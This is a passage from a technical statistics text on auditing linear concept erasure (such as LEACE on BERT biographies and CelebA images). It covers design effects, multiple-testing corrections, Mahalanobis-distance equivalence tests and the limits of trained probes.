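All these methods still assume independent vectors, but words from one document, frames from one video and photographs of one person form clusters whose members resemble each other. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this resemblance. For one coordinate, it is the share of within-class variance that comes from differences between clusters.

Suppose every cluster has k vectors and all of them share a label, as when the concept is the gender of the person photographed. The variance of a class mean is then

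(σ²/m₁) · (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The factor in parentheses is called the design effect. The effective sample size is the number of vectors divided by the design effect. The table shows this calculation for 10,000 vectors.

| Vectors per cluster | Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 1.19 | 8,400 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 3,450 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 6.7 | 1,490 |
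| 500 | 0.01 | 5.99 | 1,670 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 50.9 | 200 |

For one coordinate, the estimate of ρ is (B − W)/(B + (k − 1)W), where W is the variance within clusters and B is k times the variance of the cluster averages, both calculated within a class.

Hotelling's T² grows by the design effect too, because S measures the spread of individual vectors without accounting for the correlation between vectors from the same person. In 766 dimensions, inflating T² by about 9% is enough to make a nominal 5% test reject half the time when the means are equal. With 20 photographs per person, an intraclass correlation of only 0.0046 in every direction inflates T² by that much, and such a weak correlation is easy to miss in any single coordinate.

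The design effect is different when labels vary within clusters. If every document has the same share of nouns and verbs, anything that shifts all of a document's vectors equally cancels out of the difference between the two means. A test that assumes independence then rejects too rarely. But a document about chemistry may also shift its nouns in a different direction from its verbs, and that difference does not cancel. The formula above doesn't show which effect is larger, so the analyst has to estimate the noise from whole documents.

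### When labels are constant within clusters

The simplest remedy is to replace each cluster's vectors with their average and run the test on the averages. This would reduce the CelebA test sample from about 32,000 images to roughly 1,600 vectors, one per person. With only about two averages per dimension, Hotelling's test would lose much of its power, so Chen and Qin's test after whitening is the better choice.

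Averaging each person's images first gives every person equal weight, while the class means in the definition of guardedness give every image equal weight. The resulting class means can differ if, for example, people with many photographs tend to be actors. Averages over many images also vary less than averages over a few, which is another reason to use a test that allows unequal covariances.

A whole-cluster permutation test keeps the original vectors and their weights but shuffles the labels among people, so every photograph of a person receives that person's new label. The test is exact if the clusters of both classes, including their sizes, come from the same distribution. Studentising the statistic with variances estimated from whole clusters makes the test robust to unequal covariances.

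The number of clusters limits how small the p-value can be. With three clusters per class, there are 20 ways to assign the labels, and swapping the two classes leaves T² unchanged. The p-value therefore can't fall below 2/20 = 0.10, even if each cluster contains thousands of vectors. With four clusters per class, the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03.

### When labels vary within clusters

Some datasets contain one vector of each class per cluster. For example, each video might supply one frame in which a hand touches an object and one in which it does not. An analyst can subtract the no-contact vector from the contact vector in each video and test whether the differences average zero. The threshold comes from recomputing the test statistic many times, randomly flipping the signs of the differences each time. This test is exact if the differences are symmetric around zero. Without symmetry,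 it is still valid in large samples if the number of dimensions is fixed. If several pairs come from the same video, their signs should be flipped or kept together.

Words in documents need a more general method. The cluster bootstrap resamples whole documents, so it preserves whatever dependence exists within them. Since bootstrapping a sum of squares can fail in high dimension, it is best to reduce each vector to one number first:

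1. Train a linear probe on the edited vectors from half of the test documents, and keep its weights w.
2. In the other half, compute the score wᵀx for every word and the difference between the average scores of the two classes.
3. Draw as many documents as there are in that half, with replacement, and recompute the difference from all their words.
4. Repeat the third step about 2,000 times. The standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error of the original difference.
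5. Divide the original difference by this standard error and reject equal means at the 5% level if the ratio exceeds 1.645.

The threshold is one-sided, as in the earlier t-test along a learned direction. The bootstrap tends to underestimate the standard error when there are fewer than a few dozen documents, even if each document has many words.

Another option is to shuffle labels within each document, which keeps each document's shared features in place. The test is then exact only if the words of a document are interchangeable once their labels are removed. That is unlikely for contextual encoders such as BERT, because neighbouring words influence each other's representations.

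### Testing many layers, concepts or class pairs

An audit of 10 concepts at each of 12 layers requires 120 tests. If every erasure were perfect, testing at the 5% level would still produce six rejections on average. The Bonferroni correction tests each hypothesis at 0.05/120, or about 0.0004, which limits the chance of any false rejection to 5%.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never rejects fewer hypotheses. It sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/N, the second with 0.05/(N − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. For four layers with p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020 and 0.30, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. Holm's method rejects for the first three layers, while Bonferroni, which compares every p-value with 0.0125, rejects only for the first two.

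Chen and Qin faced a similar problem when testing many sets of genes, and suggested either the Bonferroni correction or control of the false discovery rate, the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. Controlling the false discovery rate suits an engineer who is looking for layers to repair and can tolerate a few false rejections. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure controls this rate under any dependence between the tests, but with 120 tests its thresholds are about 5.4 times stricter than those of the more common Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

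Layers of one model usually give strongly related results, because the same inputs pass through all of them. A permutation test can account for this by applying each shuffle of the labels to every layer at once. The analyst converts the layers' statistics to a common scale and records the largest value across layers for each shuffle. A layer's adjusted p-value is the share of shuffles, counting the original labelling as one, whose largest value is at least as large as that layer's observed statistic. If the layers behave almost identically, this test has almost as much power as a test of a single layer, whereas Bonferroni still corrects for 12 separate tests.

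Running many tests also increases the number of shuffles each one needs. The smallest p-value a permutation test can give with B shuffles is 1/(B + 1). For the 153 pairs of parts of speech, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/153, so each test needs at least 3,059 shuffles to be able to reject.

Every correction that guards against false reports of leakage also makes real leakage harder to detect. For a test with 80% power at the 5% level, the Bonferroni correction for 120 tests lowers the power to about 20%. Adding irrelevant concepts or layers to an audit therefore makes every erasure more likely to pass. An analyst should fix the list of tests in advance and report both uncorrected and corrected p-values.

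## Showing that the remaining difference is small enough

When a test has little power, failing to reject equal means is weak evidence of erasure. An eraser fitted on finite data also almost never makes the means exactly equal. An auditor can instead decide in advance on the largest acceptable difference, called the equivalence margin, and test whether the remaining D is below it. The burden of proof is then on whoever claims that the erasure worked.

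### What a linear probe gains from D

The Mahalanobis distance D determines the best R² that a linear probe can reach in the population. If p is the share of women and D uses the average of the two class covariances, weighted by class size, the identity that links T² to a least-squares probe becomes

R² = p(1 − p)D² / (1 + p(1 − p)D²).

The formula holds for distributions of any shape, because least squares uses only means and covariances.

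AUROC and accuracy depend on the shape too. If both classes are normal with the same covariance, the best linear score has class means D standard deviations apart. The difference between a random woman's score and a random man's has a standard deviation of √2 in these units, so the AUROC is Φ(D/√2). With the decision threshold halfway between the means, the probe classifies a share Φ(D/2) of each class correctly, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in the two classes, is also Φ(D/2).

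*Measuring Sex Differences and Similarities* (Del Giudice, 2022) lists these conversions along with a tail ratio, Φ(D − 2)/Φ(−2). In this example, the ratio is the share of women who score more than two standard deviations above the men's mean, divided by the share of men who do.

| D | R², equal classes | R², one class 5% | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Tail ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25% | 0.05% | 0.528 | 52.0% | 1.3 |
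| 0.2 | 1.0% | 0.19% | 0.556 | 54.0% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 1.2% | 0.638 | 59.9% | 2.9 |
| 1 | 20% | 4.5% | 0.760 | 69.1% | 7.0 |
| 2 | 50% | 16% | 0.921 | 84.1% | 22 |

For comparison, men and women differ by 1.63 standard deviations in adult height, which gives an AUROC of 0.88.

When one class is rare, R² can be small even if the signal is useful. When D is 1, a probe for a 5% class explains only 4.5% of the label's variance, but it ranks a random member of that class above a random non-member 76% of the time.

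### Why the plug-in distance is too large

The obvious estimate of D² is δ̂ᵀS⁻¹δ̂, which puts the sample means and covariance into the definition. Like ‖δ̂‖², it is too large on average because of sampling error. If the covariance is known, the average excess is

d(1/m₀ + 1/m₁).

With 4,096 dimensions and 2,000 vectors per class, this comes to about 4.1. An analyst who accepted the estimate would report a D of 2.0 and an AUROC of 0.92 for a representation with no mean difference. Repeating the measurement wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the estimate's standard deviation is only about 0.09.

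Estimating the covariance from the same sample adds to the bias. Wang, Weng and colleagues (2024), statisticians at the US Food and Drug Administration, give the exact average for normal data in *A Multivariate Equivalence Test Based on Mahalanobis Distance with a Data-Driven Margin*:

(m − 2)/(m − d − 3) · (D² + d(1/m₀ + 1/m₁)).

With 5,000 vectors per class in 4,096 dimensions and equal population means, the average is 2.8, compared with 1.6 for a known covariance. Reversing the formula gives an unbiased estimate:

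D̂² = (m − d − 3)/(m − 2) · δ̂ᵀS⁻¹δ̂ − d(1/m₀ + 1/m₁).

This estimate can be negative. Del Giudice replaces negative values with zero, which is sensible for a single reported distance. When averaging over folds or layers, it is better to keep them, because replacing them with zero would bias the average upward. *Focused median bias reduction* (2026) instead adjusts the estimate so that it falls below the true value close to half the time, which also reduced its average error compared with the maximum likelihood estimate.

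### The cross-validated distance

Neuroscientists face the same bias in representational similarity analysis, where they measure how differently a brain region responds to two conditions, such as moving the thumb and moving the index finger. A noisier scan makes every pair of activity patterns look further apart. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam, 2016) analyses a remedy that multiplies independent estimates of the difference instead of squaring one estimate.

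If the true gap in one coordinate is zero, one half of the data might still give a gap of 0.3 and the other half −0.2. The square of their average is positive, as it would be for almost any errors. The product of the two estimates is −0.06, and over many repetitions such products average zero because the errors in the two halves are unrelated.

For an erased representation, the analyst divides the test sample into M parts. Let δ̂ⱼ be the mean difference in part j and δ̂₋ⱼ the average of the mean differences in the other parts. The cross-validated squared distance is

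D̂²cv = (1/M) Σⱼ δ̂ⱼᵀΣ⁻¹δ̂₋ⱼ.

(Diedrichsen and colleagues also divide by the number of coordinates, to compare brain regions of different sizes.) With v = 1/m₀ + 1/m₁, parts of equal size and a known covariance Σ, its variance is

4D²v + 2dv² · M/(M − 1).

In the example with 4,096 dimensions and 2,000 vectors per class, five parts give an estimate that centres on zero with a standard deviation of 0.10. More parts lower the second term, but going beyond ten changes little. Chen and Qin's statistic on whitened vectors is almost the extreme case, in which each part contains one woman and one man.

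The estimate stays unbiased even when vectors within a part depend on each other, as long as the parts are independent. In brain scans, responses measured close together in time overlap, so Diedrichsen and colleagues use separate scanning runs as the parts. For photographs or text, each person or document should stay within one part. The variance formula, however, assumes that v correctly describes the noise, so with clustered data an analyst should estimate v from the variation between parts.

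The covariance Σ should be estimated from the eraser's fitting sample, restricted to the retained subspace. The inverse of a covariance estimated from n normal vectors is too large by a factor of (n − 2)/(n − d − 3) on average, so the analyst divides by that factor. Diedrichsen and colleagues had too few time points for a stable inverse, and they recommend moving the covariance estimate about 40% of the way towards a diagonal matrix. This adjustment works well for comparing brain patterns, but it changes the distance being estimated. It overstates the variance in the directions with the least variance, so the result can be far below the D that an unrestricted linear probe could exploit.

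### The equivalence test

Drug regulators have a long-standing version of this problem. A manufacturer of a generic drug has to show that its product matches the original, and a failure to find a difference isn't enough. Wang and colleagues describe the test for products with many measured components. Its null hypothesis is that the products differ too much:

H₀: D ≥ Δ, against the alternative D < Δ,

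where Δ is the equivalence margin. Rejecting H₀ now supports the claim of similarity. At the 5% level, an eraser that leaves a D of Δ or more has at most a 5% chance of passing.

An equivalent procedure is to compute an upper confidence bound on D and compare it with the margin. *Modified confidence intervals for the Mahalanobis distance* (Garthwaite, Elfadaly and Crawford, 2017) describes how Benjamin Reiser's method obtains such bounds from the noncentral F distribution. The steps for an erased representation with r retained dimensions are as follows.

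1. Fix Δ before looking at the test sample.
2. Compute F from Hotelling's test on the edited test vectors.
3. Find the noncentrality λᵤ at which a noncentral F variable with r and m − r − 1 degrees of freedom would fall at or below the observed F only 5% of the time. A larger noncentrality would make such a small F even less likely.
4. Convert it to a distance: Dᵤ = √(λᵤ · m/(m₀m₁)).
5. Accept the eraser only if Dᵤ is below Δ.

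The bound lies above the true D in 95% of samples if the data are normal with equal covariances. The earlier correction, which divides T² by 1 + m/n, does not apply here because it removes the difference due to estimation error, and a probe can use that difference whatever its cause.

If the observed F is small enough, no λᵤ satisfies the third step, and the method sets the bound to zero. With 766 retained dimensions and a large test sample, this happens when F is below about 0.92. Garthwaite and colleagues consider a bound of zero implausible when comparing one patient with a population, but possibly reasonable when comparing two population means, which can be equal. But an eraser's residual is almost never exactly zero, so in this case a report should state only that D is below the margin.

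More test data make it easier to certify an adequate eraser. The eraser fitted on 256,000 biographies has an expected D of 0.11. With 2,000 test vectors in two equal classes, the ordinary test would fail to reject equal means more than 90% of the time, which an analyst might report as a success. But the upper bound on D would typically be about 0.43, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.62. With 10,000 vectors, the typical bound falls to 0.20, or an AUROC of 0.56.

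The size of the fitting sample limits how small a margin an eraser can meet. Suppose the margin is an AUROC of 0.55, which corresponds to a D of 0.178. The biographies eraser would have an 80% chance of passing with about 24,000 test vectors. An eraser fitted on 100,000 vectors leaves a D of about 0.175, just inside the margin. It would have about a 10% chance of passing even with 100,000 test vectors, so its owner should collect more fitting data.

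Violations of the assumptions can also lead to the wrong verdict. Photographs of the same person inflate T², which raises the bound and makes the test too strict. Anything that lowers T² is more dangerous, because the test could then certify an eraser that leaves too large a difference between the class means. In the earlier example, where one class makes up 10% of the data and has 10% less variance than the rest, T² is about 8% too small. With 10,000 vectors, this lowers the estimate of D² by about 0.07, which is more than twice the squared margin of 0.032.

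The cross-validated distance avoids this bias. Its upper bound is the solution of

D²ᵤ = D̂²cv + 1.645 · √(4D²ᵤv + 2dv² · M/(M − 1)).

D²ᵤ also appears under the square root because estimates of larger distances are noisier. When Diedrichsen and colleagues compared two equal but nonzero distances using the variance for a distance of zero, a nominal 5% test rejected 9% of the time. Using the variance at the estimated distance brought the rate back to 5%. If the class covariances differ, the noise term should use the variance formula for Chen and Qin's statistic.

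A claim about several layers or concepts needs no Bonferroni correction if all of them must pass. The test can wrongly certify the whole set only if it passes at least one eraser that is outside the margin, and each such eraser has at most a 5% chance of passing. He and colleagues use this rule for a hypothesis with two parts, taking the larger of the two p-values. The rule lowers power, since one unlucky result is enough to fail the set.

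### Bounds with more dimensions than samples

The noncentral F bound needs more test vectors than dimensions, but estimating how well a linear probe could perform takes fewer. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (2018) shows that when d-dimensional data have the same variance in every direction, a number of samples proportional to √d is enough to estimate the share of label variance that the best linear function explains, while finding that function takes a number proportional to d. For 4,096 dimensions, √d is only 64, but the result leaves out a constant factor that may be large.

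More samples are needed when the covariance is unknown. If the label is a linear function of the representation plus independent noise, the paper's method needs on the order of d^(1 − √ε) samples to estimate the noise variance to within ε. For an ε of 0.01, the exponent is 0.9. The paper also extends the method to estimate the error of the best linear classifier under a particular model of two-valued labels.

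Even an accurate estimate can leave an upper bound too high for certification. In the interpretability experiment with 300 prompts and 4,096-dimensional activations, the upper bound on D would be about 1.4, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.84, even if a very large fitting sample supplied the whitening matrix and the cross-validated distance were exactly zero. With 4,096 prompts, the bound would be 0.39, an AUROC of 0.61. Lowering it to an AUROC of 0.55 would take about 20,000 prompts, nearly five times the dimension.

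An analyst with fewer samples than dimensions can therefore rule out a large remaining difference but cannot show that the difference is small. Even ruling out a large difference requires assumptions about the covariance if the fitting sample is too small for whitening. A regularised distance can support a narrower claim about probes with a matching penalty on large weights.

### Choosing the margin

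Whether a difference counts as small depends on the use. Wang and colleagues note that drug researchers have struggled to agree on a single margin for many different problems. Jacob Cohen suggested calling differences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations small, medium and large, but these conventional labels don't help either. Del Giudice points out that Cohen meant them as guesses for planning studies when nothing better was available.

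Balanced accuracy may be the natural scale for a classifier that makes a yes-or-no decision about everyone, but the tail ratio is more informative for a system that shortlists a few top candidates. At a D of 0.2, a score along the worst direction would put women above the two-standard-deviation mark 1.6 times as often as men. An employer might find this unacceptable even though the balanced accuracy is only 54%. An interpretability researcher who wants to know whether a model's behaviour depends on a concept may instead set the margin relative to D before erasure, for example at a tenth of it.

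Margins set separately for each coordinate are too permissive, because a probe can combine small differences across many coordinates. *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing* (2024) covers this kind of test, which requires every mean difference to lie between its own lower and upper limits. With 768 independent coordinates, a gap of 0.05 standard deviations in each gives a combined D of 1.4 and an AUROC of 0.84.

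A coordinate-based margin can also be converted into a distance. Thomas Hoffelder's method for comparing how fast drugs dissolve starts from a vector of tolerable gaps, such as 10 units in each measurement, and computes its Mahalanobis length with the sample covariance. This makes the margin a noisy estimate, which the original test doesn't account for. In simulations by Wang and colleagues with three or four measurements, the test's false-acceptance rate differed from the intended 5% by an average of 2.7 percentage points. They reduced the average difference to 0.6 points by correcting the squared distance and the squared margin for bias, then bootstrapping the difference between the two. For an eraser, fixing Δ as a number is simpler.

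Some published margins are based on what an experiment can detect rather than on what would be acceptable. He et al. tested whether a modified version of LEACE leaks more than the original among images that share a second label, such as a diagnosis. They shuffled the concept labels in the attacker's training data, recorded the resulting AUROCs, and set the margin to the 97.5th percentile of those AUROCs minus 0.5, with a minimum of 0.02. The margin was 0.0233 for CelebA and 0.0785 for the much smaller set of chest X-rays. For normally distributed classes, AUROCs that far above 0.5 correspond to a D of 0.08 and 0.28.

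They call this "a detection margin, not a tolerance for additional leakage". The margin is wider for the X-rays than for CelebA because the X-ray measurement is noisier, even though a chest tube reveals a patient's medical history and most CelebA attributes are harmless. An engineer who used such a margin as a tolerance could make it more lenient by collecting less data.

A fixed margin can also be too narrow for the sample size. Jin and colleagues stopped an iterative erasure when the confidence interval for a probe's AUROC lay entirely between 0.45 and 0.55 at three consecutive steps. They report that this rule had "essentially no power" with 200 validation images. By a standard approximation, with 100 images per class and an uninformative probe, a 95% interval extends about 0.08 to either side of the estimate, so it can't fit inside the band even when the estimate is exactly 0.5. The interval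 can fit only with more than about 500 images in total, and an 80% chance of passing requires about 1,400. Passing would also show only that this particular probe is near chance, while an upper bound on D covers the best linear direction.

The analyst therefore has to plan the margin and the sample size together. They first choose Δ based on the intended use, then check that the eraser's expected residual is well below it, and finally calculate how many test vectors would give the equivalence test reasonable power. If they can't obtain that many, they can report an upper bound on the remaining difference but shouldn't expect to certify the eraser.

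### A full report for the biographies

Suppose an auditor fits LEACE on 256,000 biographies and tests it on 98,000 others, 45,374 of women and 52,626 of men. BERT's vectors have 766 usable dimensions after the erasure. Before looking at the test set, the auditor sets the margin at an AUROC of 0.55, which corresponds to a D of 0.178. Hotelling's test then gives a T² of 1,070, close to the value expected from estimation error alone.

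The sample-size factor m₀m₁/m is 24,366, and the F statistic is

F = 97,233/(766 · 97,998) · 1,070 = 1.386.

The plug-in estimate of D² is 1,070/24,366 = 0.0439, which gives a D of 0.21. This alone would put the eraser outside the margin. Correcting for bias gives

D̂² = 97,231/97,998 · 0.0439 − 766/24,366 = 0.0121,

or a D of 0.11. About 72% of the plug-in value of D² was therefore noise.

For the upper bound, the auditor raises the noncentrality until an F of 1.386 or less has a probability of only 5%. This happens at a λᵤ of about 386, so Dᵤ = √(386/24,366) = 0.126. The auditor's report could look like this:

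| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Eraser | LEACE, fitted on 256,000 biographies |
| Test sample | 45,374 women and 52,626 men, none used for fitting |
| Retained dimensions | 766 |
| Margin, set in advance | D = 0.178 (AUROC 0.55) |
| Test of equal means | T² = 1,070, F = 1.386, p below 10⁻⁹ |
| Estimated D, corrected for bias | 0.11 |
| 95% upper bound on D | 0.126 |
| Best linear probe at the upper bound | R² 0.4%, AUROC 0.535, balanced accuracy 52.5% |
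| Verdict | Gender remains detectable, but the difference is within the margin |

The R² in the table follows from D for any distribution, but the AUROC and balanced accuracy values rely on the classes being normal with equal covariances. The auditor should also repeat the calculation with the cross-validated distance and investigate any noticeable difference between the two bounds.

The test of equal means and the equivalence test have compatible results here. The means almost certainly differ, and the difference is almost certainly smaller than the margin. An auditor who reported only the p-value from the test of equal means would have failed the eraser, even though it leaves almost no information that a linear probe could use.

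By contrast, the chest-tube eraser, with its residual D of about 1, would fail at any margin that a hospital is likely to accept. He and colleagues' test folds contain about 3,850 images each, about 285 of them with a tube. For normally distributed data, the upper bound on D from such a fold would typically be about 1.2, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.80.

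## What the test shows and misses compared with a trained probe

A mean test and a trained linear probe look for the same signal in an erased representation. The mean test is better at detecting a weak signal, while the probe measures how well one attack works. Both can miss attacks that use a threshold, a nonlinear classifier or knowledge of someone's subgroup.

### How the auditor's choices affect the result

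In the population, an unrestricted linear probe beats the best constant exactly when the class means differ. In practice, a probe's score also depends on how much data it was trained on. For example, with 768 dimensions of equal variance, two equally large classes and a D of 0.5, the best possible AUROC is 0.64. A probe that uses the mean difference in its training data as weights would reach about 0.54 with 1,000 training vectors, 0.59 with 10,000 and 0.63 with 100,000.

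Regularisation mostly affects directions with little variance, as it does in the ridge test. Adding a penalty of ρ times the squared length of the weights to a squared-error probe's loss shrinks its weight along a principal direction with variance ℓ to ℓ/(ℓ + ρ) of the unpenalised value. With ρ = 1, the weight along the lowest-variance direction of the V-JEPA 2 features would shrink to about 1% of its unpenalised value.

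Stopping the optimiser early has a similar effect. The largest variance in those features was about 91,000 times the smallest, so gradient descent with a step size of one over the largest variance would take about 63,000 steps to get halfway to the best weight along the direction with the smallest variance.

A badly trained probe usually makes an erasure look better than it is, while a badly chosen mean test can be wrong in either direction. Ignoring the covariance can hide a real difference between the class means, and pooling unequal covariances can cause many false positives.

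### The power lost by testing accuracy

An auditor can turn a probe into a test by checking whether its accuracy on held-out data is significantly above chance. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing*, worked out how much power this loses. They assumed normal data with a shared covariance matrix, a dimension proportional to the sample size, and a difference so small that even the best classifier's accuracy approaches 50%. If the covariance is known, the classes are equally large and half of the m vectors train the probe, then

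power ≈ Φ(−z + mD²/√(32πd)).

For a mean test that uses all m vectors and the same covariance, the second term is mD²/√(32d). The accuracy test's signal-to-noise ratio is therefore 1/√π (about 0.564) times that of the mean test, so the accuracy test needs about 1.77 times as many vectors for the same power. It needs more if the classes are unequal or the split is uneven. Kim and colleagues found the same factor when they compared probes that ignore the covariance with Bai and Saranadasa's test.

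The factor combines two losses. Training on half of the data multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by 1/√2, or 0.71, as it does for the t-test along a learned direction. Recording only whether each prediction is right, not how far its score is from the threshold, multiplies the ratio by another √(2/π), or 0.80.

With 4,096 dimensions of equal variance and a D of 0.5, a sum-of-squares test needs about 3,700 vectors for 80% power, and a test of the probe's accuracy needs about 6,500. The probe's accuracy would average only about 52%, which is enough to detect the difference but nearly useless for classification.

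*Better-than-chance classification for signal detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2021) compares mean tests with accuracy tests in simulations designed to resemble brain-imaging and genetic data. The basic simulation used 40 normally distributed vectors with 23 coordinates and was repeated 1,000 times. The mean tests had more power than the accuracy tests, most visibly at a D of about 1.1. The result was similar with 400 vectors and 230 coordinates. The advantage was smaller for heavy-tailed data, which agrees with the theory of Kim and colleagues, in which accuracy tests lose less power when the tails are heavier.

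In a 2016 preprint of the same study, they also analysed brain scans of about 200 people who had listened to 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds. They tested many small regions, each with 27 measurements, for a difference between the two kinds of sound. A standardised sum-of-squares test found a difference in 1,232 regions, and a test based on the accuracy of a linear support vector machine found one in 441. Both tests found a difference in 399 of these regions. They used the same permutation scheme and limited the false discovery rate to 5%, so the accuracy test probably missed many real differences.

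In the preprint, the mean test's advantage over a trained probe depended on the direction in which the classes differed. When that direction had low variance, neither approach was clearly better, and tests without regularisation did best.

Accuracy also takes only a few values in small samples. If a fixed probe classifies 40 vectors, chance gives at least 26 correct 4.0% of the time and at least 25 correct 7.7% of the time. A 5% test must therefore require 26, which makes its actual false-alarm rate 4.0%. A test on the scores avoids this problem. Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, use the classifier's estimated probabilities to approximate a likelihood-ratio test. They argue that this avoids the loss of information from using accuracy in large samples.

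### What a probe adds

A held-out AUROC of 0.62 shows an auditor how well an attacker with the same probe and amount of training data can separate the classes. Unlike the conversion from D to AUROC, it doesn't assume that the classes are normally distributed. People can also interpret it without knowing what a Mahalanobis distance is. Rosenblatt and colleagues note that accuracy is the right thing to test when the goal is to find out whether a particular predictor works, as in a brain–computer interface.

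A successful probe proves that a signal is there, but a failed one is only weak evidence that other probes would fail. As with a mean test, statistical significance doesn't measure how strong the signal is. *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy in the Neurosciences* (2014) points out that accuracy can be significantly above chance when its true value is only 51%.

Kim and colleagues recommend a specialised test when data are scarce and the analyst can specify the kind of difference to look for. They prefer a flexible classifier when data are plentiful and the difference is hard to describe in advance. A specialised test suits linear guardedness because the theorem specifies exactly which difference to look for. Testing whether an attacker can recover gender by any means calls for a flexible classifier.

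### Equal means with 95% accuracy

Thresholded accuracy is not a convex loss, so equal means don't limit it to chance. Suppose that one coordinate is always 0 for class A. For class B it is −1 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1. The mean of class B is

0.9 · (−1) + 0.1 · 9 = 0,

the same as that of class A. A classifier that predicts B whenever the value is below −0.5 gets every member of A right and 90% of B, which gives a balanced accuracy of 95%. Ranking has the same problem, because a random member of A has a higher value than a random member of B 90% of the time.

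The rare value of 9 explains why no linear probe can beat a constant under cross-entropy. Suppose the classes are equally common and a logistic probe uses x + 0.5 as the log-odds of class A. It has the same threshold of −0.5, so its accuracy is also 95%. But it gives almost no probability to the correct class when x is 9, which raises its average cross-entropy to 0.93, worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50%. A logistic probe trained to convergence on enough data would approach a constant prediction and miss the signal, as Hotelling's test does.

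In a more extreme version of the example, class B takes the value −1 with probability 0.99 and 99 with probability 0.01. The means are still equal, but the balanced accuracy rises to 99.5%. It can't reach 100%, because if a threshold separated the classes perfectly, their means would differ.

Such large gaps occur only with very skewed or otherwise unusual distributions. If a score is normally distributed with the same mean in both classes and 10% more variance in one, the best single threshold has a balanced accuracy of only 50.6%. An auditor can look for unusual distributions by plotting each class's scores along a few directions or by comparing the class medians, which are 0 and −1 in the first example.

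A small improvement in cross-entropy can also hide high accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a classifier that always gives the correct label slightly more than half of the probability. At 51%, its accuracy is perfect, but its cross-entropy is 0.673, barely below the 0.693 it would get by giving both labels 50%. An unrestricted linear probe could scale up its weights and bring the loss close to zero, so this problem arises only when something limits the probe's confidence. An auditor who uses a strongly regularised probe should therefore report its accuracy or AUROC as well as its loss.

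### Nonlinear classifiers

Suppose women's edited vectors are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), men's are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and all four points are equally common. Both class means are (0, 0), so gender is linearly guarded. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, and a small neural network can easily learn to compute it.

He and colleagues found a large difference of this kind. After LEACE, linear attackers on the CelebA photographs did only slightly better than chance, with an average AUROC of at most 0.554. Multilayer perceptrons, which are simple neural networks, reached 0.863 to 0.903 on the same data. An auditor who reported only the linear result would have missed most of the remaining information.

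A mean test can also detect nonlinear signals if it runs on nonlinear features. In the four-point example, adding the product as a third coordinate makes the class means differ by 2. Rosenblatt and colleagues argue in their preprint that a mean test can use whatever feature space a classifier uses. But 766 retained dimensions have 293,761 squares and pairwise products, far too many for Hotelling's test on the biographies.

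Kernel methods compare means in such large feature spaces without computing every feature. Akbari and colleagues use one, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, in their nonlinear eraser, Obliviator. The criterion adds up the squared covariances between features of the representation and features of the label. With a two-valued label, this sum is proportional to the squared distance between the class means in the kernel's feature space. For suitable kernels, the criterion is zero only if the representation and the label are independent.

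The choice of features still matters for erasure. Akbari and colleagues point out that earlier kernel erasers removed the linear signal in one feature space. This protects only against linear predictors in that space, so a classifier that applies another nonlinear transformation can still recover the concept.

*MANCE* instead trains a multilayer perceptron to predict the concept and moves each vector in a direction that makes the prediction harder. To preserve other information, it restricts these moves to directions in which nearby unedited vectors vary. After every eight rounds it trains a new network from scratch, because removing the easiest signal can expose another. An auditor also has to train a new network on the final vectors, because one trained before or during the erasure may fail on them where a new one would succeed.

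### Differences within subgroups

In the four-point example, the second coordinate reveals gender once the first is known. Among people whose first coordinate is 1, women have a second coordinate of 1 and men have −1. Among people whose first coordinate is −1, the signs are reversed. These differences cancel in the overall means, but within either subgroup, a linear classifier can recover gender perfectly.

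He and colleagues found a less extreme version of this in their chest X-rays. They wanted to hide whether an image shows a chest tube while still letting others use the vectors to diagnose a collapsed lung. 88% of images with a tube show a collapsed lung and 11% of those without one do, so someone who knew only the diagnosis could predict the tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

After LEACE, the edited vectors still revealed information beyond the diagnosis. When He and colleagues compared images with the same diagnosis, their strongest attackers had an AUROC of 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797). Logistic probes could use part of this signal, as described earlier. An auditor might miss it by looking only at results across all images, where an attacker with only the edited vectors had an AUROC of 0.804, lower than that of the diagnosis alone.

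Some of this leakage is unavoidable if the vectors are to remain useful for linear diagnosis. Write μ₁ for the mean vector of images with a collapsed lung and μ₀ for the mean of those without. If images with and without a tube had equal means within each diagnosis, their overall means would be

0.88μ₁ + 0.12μ₀ with a tube and 0.11μ₁ + 0.89μ₀ without one.

The difference between the overall means is 0.77(μ₁ − μ₀), so they could be equal only if μ₁ = μ₀. In that case no linear probe could beat a constant at predicting the diagnosis. He and colleagues prove this conflict for any two-valued task and concept that are associated. The auditor therefore has to decide, before running a test, whether the means should be equal overall or within each subgroup.

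To test within subgroups, an auditor can proceed as follows.

1. Choose the subgroups in advance and divide the test sample accordingly.
2. Leave the fitted eraser unchanged, and compute the class means, covariances and test statistic separately in each subgroup. The division by 1 + m/n no longer applies, because an ordinary eraser has not equalised the subgroup means.
3. Use Holm's method to decide which subgroups show a difference.
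4. To certify the erasure, require the upper bound on D to be below the margin in every subgroup.

Averaging the mean differences over subgroups would be simpler, but opposite differences can cancel, as they do in the four-point example.

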